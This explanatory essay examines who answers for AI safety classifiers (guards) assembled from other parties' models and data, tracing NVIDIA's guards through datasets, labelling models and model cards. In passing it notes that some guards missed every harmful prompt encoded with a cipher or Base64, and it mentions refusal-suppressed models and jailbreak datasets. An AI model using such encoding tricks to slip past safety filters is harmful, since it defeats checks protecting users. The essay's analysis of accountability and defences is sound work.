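# Who answers for an AI safety filter built from other parties' models and data

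## What a guard is built from and what it means to answer for it

A guard, also called a guardrail model or safety classifier, is an AI model dedicated to classifying text or images as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots, image generators and similar products place guards around the main model so that software can block, flag or filter whatever the guard marks as unsafe.

Most guards are built from an existing general-purpose language model, called the base model. A developer trains it further on a smaller set of labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. The examples often come from still other organisations, and the company that runs the guard may have had no part in any of this. When the guard lets through something it should have stopped, the fault may lie in the base model, the examples, the fine-tuning or the way the company set the guard up, and a different organisation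 may be responsible for each.

### Where a guard sits and how it fails

A product can screen the input to its main model, the output, or both, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. (The firm wrote it in partnership with NVIDIA, which publishes its own guards.) An input guard checks the user's prompt before the main model answers, looking for problems such as requests for private data and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk the model out of its rules. An output guard checks the answer before the user sees it, because a harmless-looking request can still produce a harmful answer. For example, a benign prompt to an image generator may yield an indecent picture. Some products screen only one side, and a single guard can also score the prompt and answer together.

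Guards make two kinds of error. Missed harm is unsafe content that a guard passes as safe, and a false alarm is safe content that it flags as unsafe. The missed-harm rate is the share of unsafe items passed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe items flagged. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for 18 published guards. The larger PolyGuard, one of the most balanced on prompts, missed 9.58% of the unsafe ones and flagged 9.11% of the safe ones.

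Although those two rates are similar, they would produce far more false alarms than misses in a product where most prompts are safe. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 prompts and 7% are harmful, roughly the toxic share in ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts from a public chatbot demo. If PolyGuard's rates carried over, it would miss about 67 of the 700 harmful prompts and flag about 847 of the 9,300 safe ones, so more than half of the prompts it flagged would be harmless.

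Other guards err strongly in one direction. In the same tests, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 2 produced many more false alarms than misses, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard erred more towards missing harmful content. Whether this imbalance is a defect depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that a consumer chat service can tolerate a few misses and should worry about blocking legitimate users, whereas a clinical tool or a child-safety system should accept more false alarms. The same guard can therefore suit one product and be a bad choice for another, and the choice belongs to whoever deploys it.

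### How one is made, and by whom

Building a guard begins with choosing a base model. That model's developer chose its training text, perhaps years earlier, and the guard starts with the base model's weaknesses, such as poor handling of a language that was scarce in that text.

The guard's developer then needs both harmful and harmless prompts. These can come from published collections, user logs, or staff and contractors who write them for the purpose. For safety-critical systems in general, *What's my role?* (2024) points out that several organisations and individuals may gather and curate the training data, so even this step may have no single owner.

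If the guard is to judge answers as well as prompts, somebody must generate answers, including harmful ones. Well-behaved models refuse to write those, so Wu and colleagues ran the prompts through two ordinary models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, and through altered copies of both in which an editing technique had suppressed the refusals.

For the next step, labelling, Wu and colleagues had three more models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, mark each item safe or unsafe, and took the majority vote. Human annotators stepped in where no model on the winning side could quote real evidence from the text. Wu and colleagues were building a test set, but a training set goes through the same steps. A wrong label in such a set will usually be one on which models from two different companies agreed, and "missed harm" in their results strictly means disagreement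 with the vote. Developers often outsource human labelling to low-paid workers, through firms such as Sama or through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, as *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes.

The guard's developer then fine-tunes the base model on the labelled examples. If the guard produces a score, someone also has to set a threshold, the score above which an item counts as unsafe. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. The developer may suggest a value, and the deploying company may change it. Some newer guards also accept a written safety policy at the time of use, so the deploying company writes part of the definition of "unsafe". When Artificial Analysis tested ShieldGemma, it wrote its own guideline, which covered more than the four categories of harm that Google advertises. It would be hard to hold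 Google responsible for a miss outside those four.

Deployment is the last step. The company that runs the product decides whether to screen prompts, responses, or both, what happens to flagged items, and whether anyone reviews the guard's mistakes. It may rent computers from a cloud provider, which adds another party, but one with little influence on what the guard marks as unsafe.

Wu and colleagues list the base model and training data of every guard they tested. The table groups their 18 entries by family.

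| Guard (versions tested) | Developer | Base model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1, 2 and 3 (4) | Meta | Llama 2, 3, 3.1 and 3.2 (Meta) | HH-RLHF and in-house data |
| Llama Guard 4 (1) | Meta | Llama 4 (Meta) | In-house data |
| ShieldGemma (2) | Google | Gemma 2 (Google) | HH-RLHF and in-house data |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (1) | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3 |
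| WildGuard (1) | Ai2 | Mistral v0.3 (Mistral) | WildGuardTrain |
| PolyGuard (2) | Carnegie Mellon and Ai2 | Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | PolyGuardMix |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (1) | OpenAI | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | In-house data |
| Octopus (1) | Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | S-Eval |
| Qwen3Guard (3) | Alibaba | Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | In-house data |
| YuFeng-XGuard (2) | Alibaba | Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | XGuard-Train-Open-200K and in-house data |

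Many guards share the same few sources. Fourteen of the 18 are built on a Llama or Qwen model. Six used HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released of human judgements on chatbot answers, and all six come from Meta or Google, which compete with Anthropic. A systematic gap in that dataset could therefore appear in the products of companies that never dealt with each other.

In 14 of the table's 18 cases, the guard's developer also made the base model; only NVIDIA, Ai2 and the PolyGuard team built on someone else's. Other organisations seem to be involved more through supplying data and deploying the guard. The table gives limited detail about who produced the data, because 13 entries include "in-house data", which could have come from anyone from a company's own staff to a chain of contractors.

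Even when a guard's ingredients are known, it is hard to tell which one caused a result. The larger Qwen3Guard and the larger YuFeng-XGuard share a base model, Qwen3-8B. They do about equally well on prompts, but YuFeng-XGuard is clearly better on the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. YuFeng-XGuard was trained on 2.80 million examples and Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million. Wu and colleagues think the extra data may explain the gap, but caution that data quality, labelling and tuning details could explain it too. An injured user would have far less information than researchers comparing two guards from one company.

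### Accountability, moral responsibility, liability

People use these words loosely, and a guard's failure can separate them.

Cobbe and colleagues, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, describe accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to give an account of its conduct to a forum, which weighs the account and may impose consequences. A regulator that can demand test results from a guard's developer and then fine it is such a forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) explains that defining the relationship requires specifying who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. In a rival usage, accountability is a virtue, and a company is "accountable" if it is open and responsive. That virtue is welcome, but a company can publish a great deal and still face nobody who can make it change anything.

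Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which usually depends on what someone knew and could have done. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) contrasts this backward-looking blame with accountability, which is mostly forward-looking because an actor who expects questions will keep records and take care, though punishment may follow afterwards.

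Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without blame. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Conversely, a university group that releases a free dataset with careless labels deserves some blame for the consequences, yet it may not owe anyone an explanation or any money.

### Why long chains weaken accountability

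The oldest account is the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems in 1996, when most contributors to a system worked for the same organisation, although their software might already include components from elsewhere. Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI has spread the problem across chains of organisations, each of which controls only its own part.

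The main concept in Cobbe and colleagues' paper is the accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. A company generally knows the parties it deals with directly and perhaps the ones just beyond them. Upstream developers, who supply models and data, do not know the many settings in which customers will use their products, and downstream customers, who use those products or build on them, do not know how the developers trained and tested them. Assessing a risk takes both kinds of knowledge, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no actor has enough of both. Flaws can still pass down the chain, and a customer may learn of one only when the system does something odd, and may then be unable to tell where it arose.

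*Position is Power* (2025) finds a small, concrete example of the horizon in system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give a language model. Each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt but sees only that one. A guard that takes a written policy when it is used could have the same problem.

The theory needs some adjustment to fit guards, because Cobbe and colleagues wrote mainly about hosted services, where the provider keeps the model on its own machines and can change or withdraw it at will. Developers have released all 18 guards in the table for download. A company that downloads one can test it freely and fine-tune it again, so it can learn more about the guard than a hosted service's customer could, though it still cannot see the in-house data. The developer can no longer see what happens to the guard, including whether anyone has installed a corrected version.

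People in an AI supply chain can see only part of it, and they also decline to look further. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI practitioners from companies, universities and open-source projects. Most accepted that their systems could do harm but left it to others in the chain to deal with. One, who built translation demos from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was an open-source project, and said of downstream use that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a buyer then uses to make gun barrels.

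Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that others can use without knowing what is inside. Modularity is good engineering, but engineers also learn from it that the inside of the next part is not their concern. The study's 27 interviews, partly recruited through the researchers' contacts, cannot show how common this attitude is, and none of the projects described is a guard. Widder and Nafus also found exceptions. One engineer, possibly the only person to look at the data, went through a client's training videos of garment workers on fifteen-hour shifts, and her team quietly let the project drop.

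A third obstacle is deliberate. Cobbe and colleagues note that providers write contracts that keep control of the product but disclaim liability for what happens through its use. *No One to Blame* (2026), a more recent attempt at a full catalogue, sorts the conditions under which no one can be held to account for an AI system into nine categories. It lists gaps between organisations separately from the inability to trace causes through the system itself. A perfect record of suppliers would close the gaps between organisations but would not solve the puzzle of Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard.

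### Sharing the burden, or giving it all to the last company

One answer is to divide accountability according to influence. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) propose allocating it by each actor's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. They write about regulated firms, such as banks, that use AI bought from others. Such a firm may not know of a risk because a supplier kept it confidential, the supplier never noticed it, or it arises only when two suppliers' parts interact. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm primarily responsible but also hold the suppliers accountable. Their main subject is AI that acts on its own, which a guard does not do, but the three reasons for ignorance also apply to guards.

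Knowledge is the weak item in the list, because a company that answers only for what it knows benefits from knowing little. Reed and colleagues note that a firm can plausibly plead ignorance if it barely monitors its system, whereas close monitoring produces evidence against it. The test therefore has to be what a party could have found out with reasonable effort.

The opposing view holds that the party closest to the user should answer for the whole guard, because that party chose it, earns money from the product, and can be found by the injured person. If that party must pay regardless of cause, it has a strong reason to question its suppliers and demand contracts that require them to reimburse it. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where scholars discuss recent legal writing, the many-hands problem has prompted arguments for strict liability for algorithmic systems, and for enterprise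 liability, which puts the cost on the business as a whole.

Some regulators already apply a similar principle. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument and held that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible. They add that in practice such rules come closer to requiring due diligence, because regulators are more lenient with firms that followed official guidance.

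This seems right as a rule about who pays the victim first, but it does much less to get the guard repaired. A small company that deploys a downloaded guard cannot correct training data it has never seen, and it has almost no bargaining power against Meta or Google. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a law that places duties about design and training on downstream companies may shield the developers who could carry them out, and may tempt the downstream companies to vouch for things they cannot check. Having the downstream company pay first and then recover the money from whoever caused the fault would answer much of this objection, but only if the contracts allow it and someone can show where the fault came from.

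That requires knowing who supplied whom, and public information about this is incomplete. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected over 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to extract the relationships described in them. Starting from 36 model providers, they mapped a network of about 9,700 organisations. It shows, for instance, that the labelling firm Scale AI has prepared training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

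The map doesn't show whether any of that data went into a guard. It connects organisations, but a guard's provenance, the record of where its parts came from and who changed them, concerns particular datasets and models. Private deals are missing, coverage is densest around the large model providers where the search began, and about 80% of the ties appear in just one document. The map may also miss a small contractor who labelled a few thousand prompts, since such contractors are the least likely to have issued a press release.

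### Three questions for every case

For each guard, failure and law, the following sections cover who could have known of the weakness, who could have fixed it, and who was obliged to act or pay.

Wu and colleagues tested guards on prompts disguised with a simple cipher or with Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. The first Llama Guard, WildGuard and Octopus caught none of the harmful prompts, though the three come from different developers and are built on different families of base model.

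Any of those developers could have found this out by encoding a few hundred test prompts, which takes an afternoon, and a deploying company could have run the same check on a downloaded copy. The people who labelled the training examples could not have known from the labels. To fix this, a developer could train on disguised examples, and a deploying company could decode or reject such text before it reaches the guard, without anyone's permission.

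Neither answer settles who had to act, or what they had to do. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman et al., 2025) usefully distinguishes between halting a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. For a leaking guard, these tasks could fall to different parties. The deploying company can halt the harm within minutes by switching the product off, but only someone who can retrain the guard can correct the guard itself. Contracts, licences and statutes determine whether either must do so, or must pay if they don't, and they may oblige no one.

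## NVIDIA's content-safety guards traced to their suppliers

NVIDIA's guards are easier to trace than most because the company's researchers have described in some detail how they made the training data. Wu and colleagues' inventory lists two components for the NVIDIA guard, Meta's Llama 3.1 and a dataset called Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3. To make that dataset, the researchers drew on an older dataset, at least ten other models, Google's translation service and a dozen human annotators.

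### The Aegis 2.0 dataset

The older dataset is Aegis 2.0, from January 2025, which NVIDIA later renamed Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes 34,248 samples, of which 16,880 are prompts alone and 17,368 are prompts with an answer. The labels mark each sample as safe or unsafe and sort the unsafe ones into 12 main categories of harm (such as violence, threats and self-harm) and nine finer ones.

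The prompts come from four public collections: Anthropic's hh-rlhf; a set of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks; AART, a set produced by AI-assisted red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses); and Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a responsible model should decline. Wu and colleagues' table lists hh-rlhf for six guards. The dataset also reached NVIDIA's guard through Aegis 2.0, and WildGuard because Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) took some of the prompts in *WildGuard* from it. It therefore reached at least eight of the 18 guards, two more than the table shows.

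Ghosh and colleagues generated the answers with Mistral-7B, an early model from the French company Mistral that complied with many harmful requests. This produced plenty of harmful answers but too few refusals, so they prompted Google's Gemma-2-27B to write 5,200 refusals.

Twelve annotators, all living in the United States, then labelled everything except those refusals. At least three people judged each item, and they agreed about 74% of the time. When the majority chose "Needs Caution", a label for ambiguous cases, Ghosh and colleagues treated the item as safe in training. They did this with 3,840 items, knowing it would make the guard more permissive. They note that a developer could treat the same items as unsafe instead, but a company that downloads the finished guard gets the permissive choice.

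To save effort, the annotators gave each conversation a single label, which doesn't always fit the answer. If a user asks how to mail a bomb and the model refuses, the conversation is unsafe but the answer is fine. Ghosh and colleagues therefore used the human label for the answer only when people had judged the whole conversation safe. When people had judged it unsafe, a "jury" of three models (Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B) labelled the answer by majority vote. Excluding the refusals, the jury could have labelled at most 12,168 answers, and in practice it labelled fewer.

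Those labels made a large difference to the guard that NVIDIA trained on the data. Ghosh and colleagues scored the guard using F1, which combines the share of harmful items it catches with the share of the items it flags that are actually harmful, on a scale from 0 to 100. On answers from WildGuard's test set, the guard scored about 75 with the jury's labels and 51 with the conversation labels in their place.

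### How GPT-4 influenced the labels

WildGuard's licence kept Ghosh and colleagues from taking answer labels from it directly, so they used it as a benchmark for choosing a jury of models to do the labelling. They tested four candidate models and eight ways of wording the instructions on 2,000 random samples, then chose the combination whose labels agreed best with WildGuard's. That combination left out NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4-340B, whose labels closely tracked those of the two Mistral models. The jury agreed slightly better with WildGuard without it.

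WildGuard in turn relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-4 for its training data. Ghosh and colleagues say 85% of the data was generated with GPT-4, and Rao and colleagues give similar counts, in which 75,380 of 86,759 training items, or 87%, are synthetic. The 85% is probably better read as the share GPT-4 helped to make, because it wrote only some of the synthetic text. It wrote harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, picked out jailbreak tactics from real conversations and produced some of the trickier answers. Models such as OLMo, Vicuna and Llama 3 wrote many of the other answers. GPT-4 then labelled the open models' answers, and Rao and colleagues used its labels to recategorise those that had not come out as intended.

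Rao and colleagues checked 500 of GPT-4's labels against human votes. The two matched on 92% of items for harmful prompts and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for harmful answers, the category NVIDIA used WildGuard to calibrate.

So there is a documented path from GPT-4's labels, through WildGuard and the choice of jury, to the answer labels in Aegis 2.0. Nothing that GPT-4 wrote entered Aegis 2.0 this way, and no label came from WildGuard. If all three jurors shared one wording, four candidate models and eight wordings allow only 32 juries of three, and picking one of 32 cannot transfer much of GPT-4's judgement. But it can favour a jury that already makes similar mistakes. If GPT-4 tended to accept dangerous medical advice that came with a disclaimer, and WildGuard learned to do the same, a jury with that weakness would have scored better in NVIDIA's comparison than a jury without it.

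Agreement with WildGuard does not show that this happened. Mistral made two of the three jurors and WildGuard's base model, which could explain some of the agreement. The jury also differs from WildGuard. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a guard on WildGuard's labels, it scored 93 on the answers in XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, while guards trained on the jury's labels scored 85 to 88. Rao and colleagues built that set of answers, so a guard trained on WildGuard's labels has an advantage there. A proper test would have people label the 2,000 samples and then check whether WildGuard and the jury were wrong about the same ones more often than two unrelated judges would be.

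### From English to nine languages

Aegis 2.0 is mostly in English. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) turned it into Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3, which has 386,661 samples in nine languages. They used no new human labels and relied on Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, which NVIDIA had already trained on Aegis 2.0.

An NVIDIA model built on Llama 3.1 first separated culture-specific samples from generic ones. Mixtral-8x22B then rewrote the culture-specific samples for each target culture, for instance by changing the group that an ethnic joke was about. Joshi and colleagues chose Mixtral partly because it does not refuse to rewrite harmful text. Rewriting can change whether a text is harmful, so four models labelled each new version: the V2 guard, PolyGuard, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the Llama-based NVIDIA model. The researchers kept a sample only if the majority label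 matched the label of the English original.

Joshi and colleagues then used Google Translate to translate the rewritten and generic samples into the other eight languages. To catch translations that had made harmful text harmless or the reverse, they translated each one back into English, ran the V2 guard on the original and the back-translation, and dropped the sample if the two labels differed. To catch mistakes that altered the meaning, they had another model score the translations for qualities such as fluency and accuracy, with a low pass mark.

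Joshi and colleagues also added 10,000 English jailbreak samples and translated those too. Two Mixtral models generated the prompts and answers, and the same four models voted on the labels. The researchers kept a sample only if the majority agreed with Qwen3-235B. The guard's model card, NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), lists only Qwen3-235B as the annotator of these samples. This is a fair summary, since Qwen3-235B gave every label that was kept.

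OpenAI's influence is more direct here than it was in Aegis 2.0. PolyGuard was trained on labels that GPT-4o produced, and Joshi and colleagues warn that this could cause problems for commercial users of PolyGuard. They still gave it one of the four votes on whether to keep or remove a sample, but the label itself came from Aegis 2.0 or Qwen3-235B.

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the result and called the new guard Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3. Its average F1 across eight measures in nine languages was 84.2, compared with 64.2 for the V2 guard and 83.1 for PolyGuard.

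### LoRA and the base model

NVIDIA fine-tuned all of these guards with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weight matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it was and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The tuned model then computes with

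W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

Here r, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a fixed number that scales the correction. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning would adjust 16 million numbers. With r = 8, which NVIDIA used for the v3 guard, B and A together hold 64,000. The trained B and A matrices make up the adapter.

A developer can publish the adapter by itself or merge it, which means adding it to the original weights and publishing the result, W′. NVIDIA offers the V2 guard as a separate adapter, so a user can get Meta's model from Meta and see exactly what each company contributed. For its newest guard, NVIDIA merged the adapter into Google's weights. The merged model is more convenient to use, but it doesn't show which part is NVIDIA's. However, Google publishes the original weights, so anyone can subtract them from the merged weights to recover NVIDIA's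 change, apart from small rounding errors.

Subtracting the original weights shows what NVIDIA changed, but not which part caused a given mistake, because the model uses the original weights and NVIDIA's changes together at every layer. Running the base model by itself is more informative. Joshi and colleagues gave the untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same instructions as their guards, and it scored 77.6 on prompts in nine languages. The V2 guard, which is the same model plus an adapter trained on English data, scored 63.9. The two scored about the same on answers. Meta's model therefore seems to have judged multilingual prompts better before NVIDIA tuned it, which makes the tuning responsible for the loss. NVIDIA broke no promise, given the English training data, but a company that knew only that the base model was multilingual could easily have misjudged the guard.

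### Nemotron 3.5 and its chain of suppliers

On 2 June 2026 NVIDIA released a four-billion-parameter guard that judges images as well as text. Its card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), lists Google's Gemma-3-4B-it as the base model, which replaces Meta's Llama. The guard still uses the harm categories of Aegis 2.0, and its training sources still include the v3 dataset.

It is unclear how much of the v3 dataset NVIDIA used. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model* (2026), the model card for the guard's March predecessor, reports about 86,000 training samples in total. These could include at most 22% of the v3 dataset, and NVIDIA also used other data, including images and newly written prompts and answers.

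The real images for Nemotron 3.5 came from NVIDIA's own collections and from Wikimedia. The prompts came from both people and models. Four models supplied text: a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, Gemma-3-27B, Mixtral-8x22B and an internal model that NVIDIA had trained to give unsafe answers. Annotators labelled the material on SuperAnnotate, an outside company's platform. NVIDIA does not say who employed the annotators, so they may have been staff or contractors.

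The human-labelled data lacked some cases, such as harmless prompts that lead to harmful answers. NVIDIA filled these gaps with synthetic samples, and used Qwen, Gemma-3-27B and Mistral's Pixtral to label some of them. Qwen and Gemma are listed as generating samples as well as labelling them, so a model may have labelled its own text. In March, NVIDIA used Qwen for neither task.

Nemotron 3.5 can also apply a safety policy written by the company deploying it. NVIDIA took this feature from its earlier guard, *nemotron content safety reasoning 4b* (2026), which is also based on Gemma-3-4B-it. The new guard learned to apply these policies from worked examples of reasoning written by two more Qwen models. Google Translate again supplied the other languages.

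The whole chain, from the earliest suppliers to the user, runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic released hh-rlhf, and three research teams released the other prompt collections in Aegis 2.0.
2. OpenAI made GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which produced labels for WildGuard and PolyGuard.
3. Ai2 and its university partners made WildGuard, which guided the choice of jury, and PolyGuard, which helped to filter the v3 dataset.
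4. Mistral made the model that wrote the answers in Aegis 2.0, two of the three jurors, and models that later rewrote, answered or judged samples.
5. Meta made the base model of the V2 guard, which filtered the translations.
6. Alibaba made the Qwen models that labelled the jailbreak samples and later wrote text, judged it and supplied reasoning examples.
7. Google made the base model of Nemotron 3.5, the model behind the 5,200 refusals, the third juror, another writer and judge, and the translation service.
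8. Wikimedia supplied images, and SuperAnnotate supplied the annotation platform.
9. Human annotators labelled Aegis 2.0 and, later, the new material with images.
10. NVIDIA defined the categories, chose and combined everything above, trained the adapter, merged it and published the guard.
11. The deploying company installs the guard and decides what to do with whatever it flags.

Google appears in more roles than any other outside supplier, but it made none of the decisions about which data to keep. Most of the upstream organisations only published material that NVIDIA then downloaded. Anthropic has no obvious way of knowing that its prompts are in this guard, or of checking how they are labelled. NVIDIA no longer uses Meta's model as the base, but Llama may still have influenced Nemotron 3.5, because a guard built on Llama filtered the translated samples and some of those it kept may have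 been used in training.

### A guard that filtered another model's training data

Developers also use guards to clean the training data of other models. In August 2025 NVIDIA released Nemotron Nano 9B v2, a general-purpose language model for chat, reasoning and code. NVIDIA (2025) states on the model's card that it excluded potentially illegal or harmful content from the training data with "a Gemma-3 4B-based guard model trained on Nemotron Content Safety Dataset v2". That dataset is Aegis 2.0, renamed. The guard shares a base model family and a dataset with Nemotron 3.5, but it must be a different model, because Nemotron 3.5 came out more than nine months after Nano 9B v2.

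Besides training the filter, NVIDIA used Aegis 2.0 in two other ways for the same language model. According to the technical report, *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), NVIDIA took prompts from it and three other datasets, had the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model answer them, and used guard models to check that the answers were safe. This produced only about 2,000 of the more than 11 million examples in that stage of training. NVIDIA also used Aegis 2.0, along with an internal dataset, to evaluate the finished model's safety.

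Mixtral-8x22B and Mistral-NeMo, which labelled answers for Aegis 2.0, also generated some of the synthetic text on which NVIDIA trained Nemotron Nano 9B v2. Mistral-NeMo and a Qwen model together produced almost two trillion tokens (word fragments) of it. If the guard screened that text, it was classifying output from models whose labels had helped train it. Those models may generate harmful text of a kind they mislabel as harmless, and the guard may let it through.

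A filter can do harm by missing harmful text, which then stays in the training data, or by removing legitimate text, such as a frank discussion of abuse or suicide. The language model then has less training text on a subject people may ask it for help with. These false alarms are harder to discover than misses because nobody downstream sees the removed text.

The guard and Aegis 2.0 may have had a limited role. The card does not state how much text the guard removed. One entry describes the filter as a check on synthetic data, which may mean that web pages never went through it. NVIDIA also tested the finished model on more than Aegis 2.0. But the company kept the arrangement for a later language model, *Nemotron 3 Nano*, whose safety card describes the same kind of guard and the same dataset and evaluation.

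The loop can also extend to the deploying company. NVIDIA warns that Nemotron Nano 9B v2 is weak against jailbreaks and advises users to run a guard alongside it. A company that follows this advice and picks one of NVIDIA's own guards gets a second check trained on the same dataset as the training filter. The guard may well miss the same things as the filter, in which case it would add less protection than a check that fails on different things.

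### One mislabelled category, followed down the chain

Suppose the annotators of Aegis 2.0 had marked veiled threats as safe, such as a message to a stranger that names her daughter's school. There is no evidence that they did, but threats are a plausible category for such an error because Ghosh and colleagues list them among those with too few examples.

The quality checks might not have caught the mistake. Team leads re-examined at least 15% of the work, which would expose a careless annotator, but if the guidelines were at fault, the leads would have confirmed it. The three-model jury would not have helped either, since it labelled answers only in conversations that people had already labelled unsafe.

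The V2 guard would then have learned, at least to some extent, to let veiled threats through. Llama 3.1 could presumably recognize some threats before NVIDIA tuned it, and a few bad examples might not have overridden that ability.

In the v3 dataset, the error could have spread from one English label to nine labels in nine languages. For a generic threat, the only check on the label compares the V2 guard's verdict on the original with its verdict on the returned translation. A guard that had learned the error would classify both as safe, and the sample would stay. A threat tied to a particular culture would have gone to the four-model vote, where the other three models might well have classified it as unsafe. That majority would have contradicted the original label, and the pipeline would have discarded the sample without correcting anything. Many discarded threats would have been a good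 clue that the original labels were wrong, if anyone had reviewed them.

The test scores could have hidden the problem, because the test portion of the v3 dataset comes from the same source. A guard that correctly flagged veiled threats would have lost points on it. Joshi and colleagues also used several independent test sets, which would have been more likely to expose the gap if they contained enough such threats.

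The effect on Nemotron 3.5 is hard to predict, because the new base model and newly labelled material might have closed the gap, or the older samples might have kept it open. The filter for Nemotron Nano 9B v2 was trained directly on Aegis 2.0, so it would have let threatening text into that model's training data.

NVIDIA was best placed to know about the error, because it wrote the guidelines, held every label and could see what its pipeline discarded. Outside researchers could also have found it, because the dataset is public. A company deploying the guard could have seen the error's effects by testing the guard on a few hundred veiled threats in the languages its customers use. The individual annotators could hardly have known, since the labelling software kept them from seeing one another's work. Anthropic, Mistral, Meta and Google had no part in the human labelling, so they would not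 be responsible for a fault in those labels.

Correcting Aegis 2.0 would also have been NVIDIA's job. Ghosh and colleagues report three or four passes over the training data, each taking about 15 minutes on eight NVIDIA A100 chips, so retraining the first guard takes about an hour. Having people relabel one category would take longer, though far less than the six months the whole project took. But the correction would not change the datasets and guards that already existed. NVIDIA would have to rebuild the v3 dataset and retrain each later guard, and it would be very unlikely to train Nemotron Nano 9B v2 again on some 20 trillion tokens because of one category. A deploying company could act sooner by naming veiled threats in the policy it gives Nemotron 3.5.

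NVIDIA's model cards do not oblige anyone to act. In them, NVIDIA calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility" and advises developers to make sure, with their own teams, that the model meets the requirements of their industry and use. This advice is sensible for matters the deploying company controls, such as its policy and what it does with flagged messages, but much less suited to a labelling error. The company could notice that threats were getting through. To find out why, it would have to trace the guard back to a dataset that NVIDIA first published under another name, for a guard with a different base model.

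## What the model cards of published guards disclose

A company choosing a guard will usually start with its model card, which the developer publishes to describe the model's purpose, training data, test results and limits. Tracing Nemotron 3.5 to its suppliers required reading several cards and papers. Most buyers won't read that much, so they depend on what the guard's developer chose to put in its card.

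### Where model cards and datasheets came from

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They asked developers to cover nine subjects: basic details (including the version, the licence and where to send questions), intended uses, factors that may affect performance, the choice of metrics, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They also asked for results broken down by factors such as age or skin type, because a good average can hide bad results for one group.

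Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already proposed an equivalent for data in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Some of the answers would help anyone tracing a guard's fault, such as who collected the data, whether the maintainers will correct labelling errors and how they will tell users.

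Researchers proposed both formats, and a card is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The EU AI Act requires some developers to document their models. A voluntary card gives an account of the developer's conduct, but there is no forum that could question the developer further or penalise an inadequate answer.

### Five cards compared

The comparison below covers one guard family from each of five companies. It draws on Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*; Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, which describes the image guard ShieldGemma 2; and IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, from April 2026. OpenAI split its documentation between a short card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, and a longer account of its test results, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). NVIDIA publishes a main card with separate "subcards" on subjects such as bias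 and safety, as in *Nemotron 3 Content Safety*. The NVIDIA row combines Nemotron 3 with its successor, Nemotron 3.5. Its entries on weaknesses and fault reports cover only the bias and safety subcards.

| Developer and guard | Base model named | Training data | Who labelled it | Known weaknesses | Tested against its base | Route for reporting faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout | Described, not released | Not stated | Several, some specific | No, only against Llama Guard 3 | Invites vulnerability reports |
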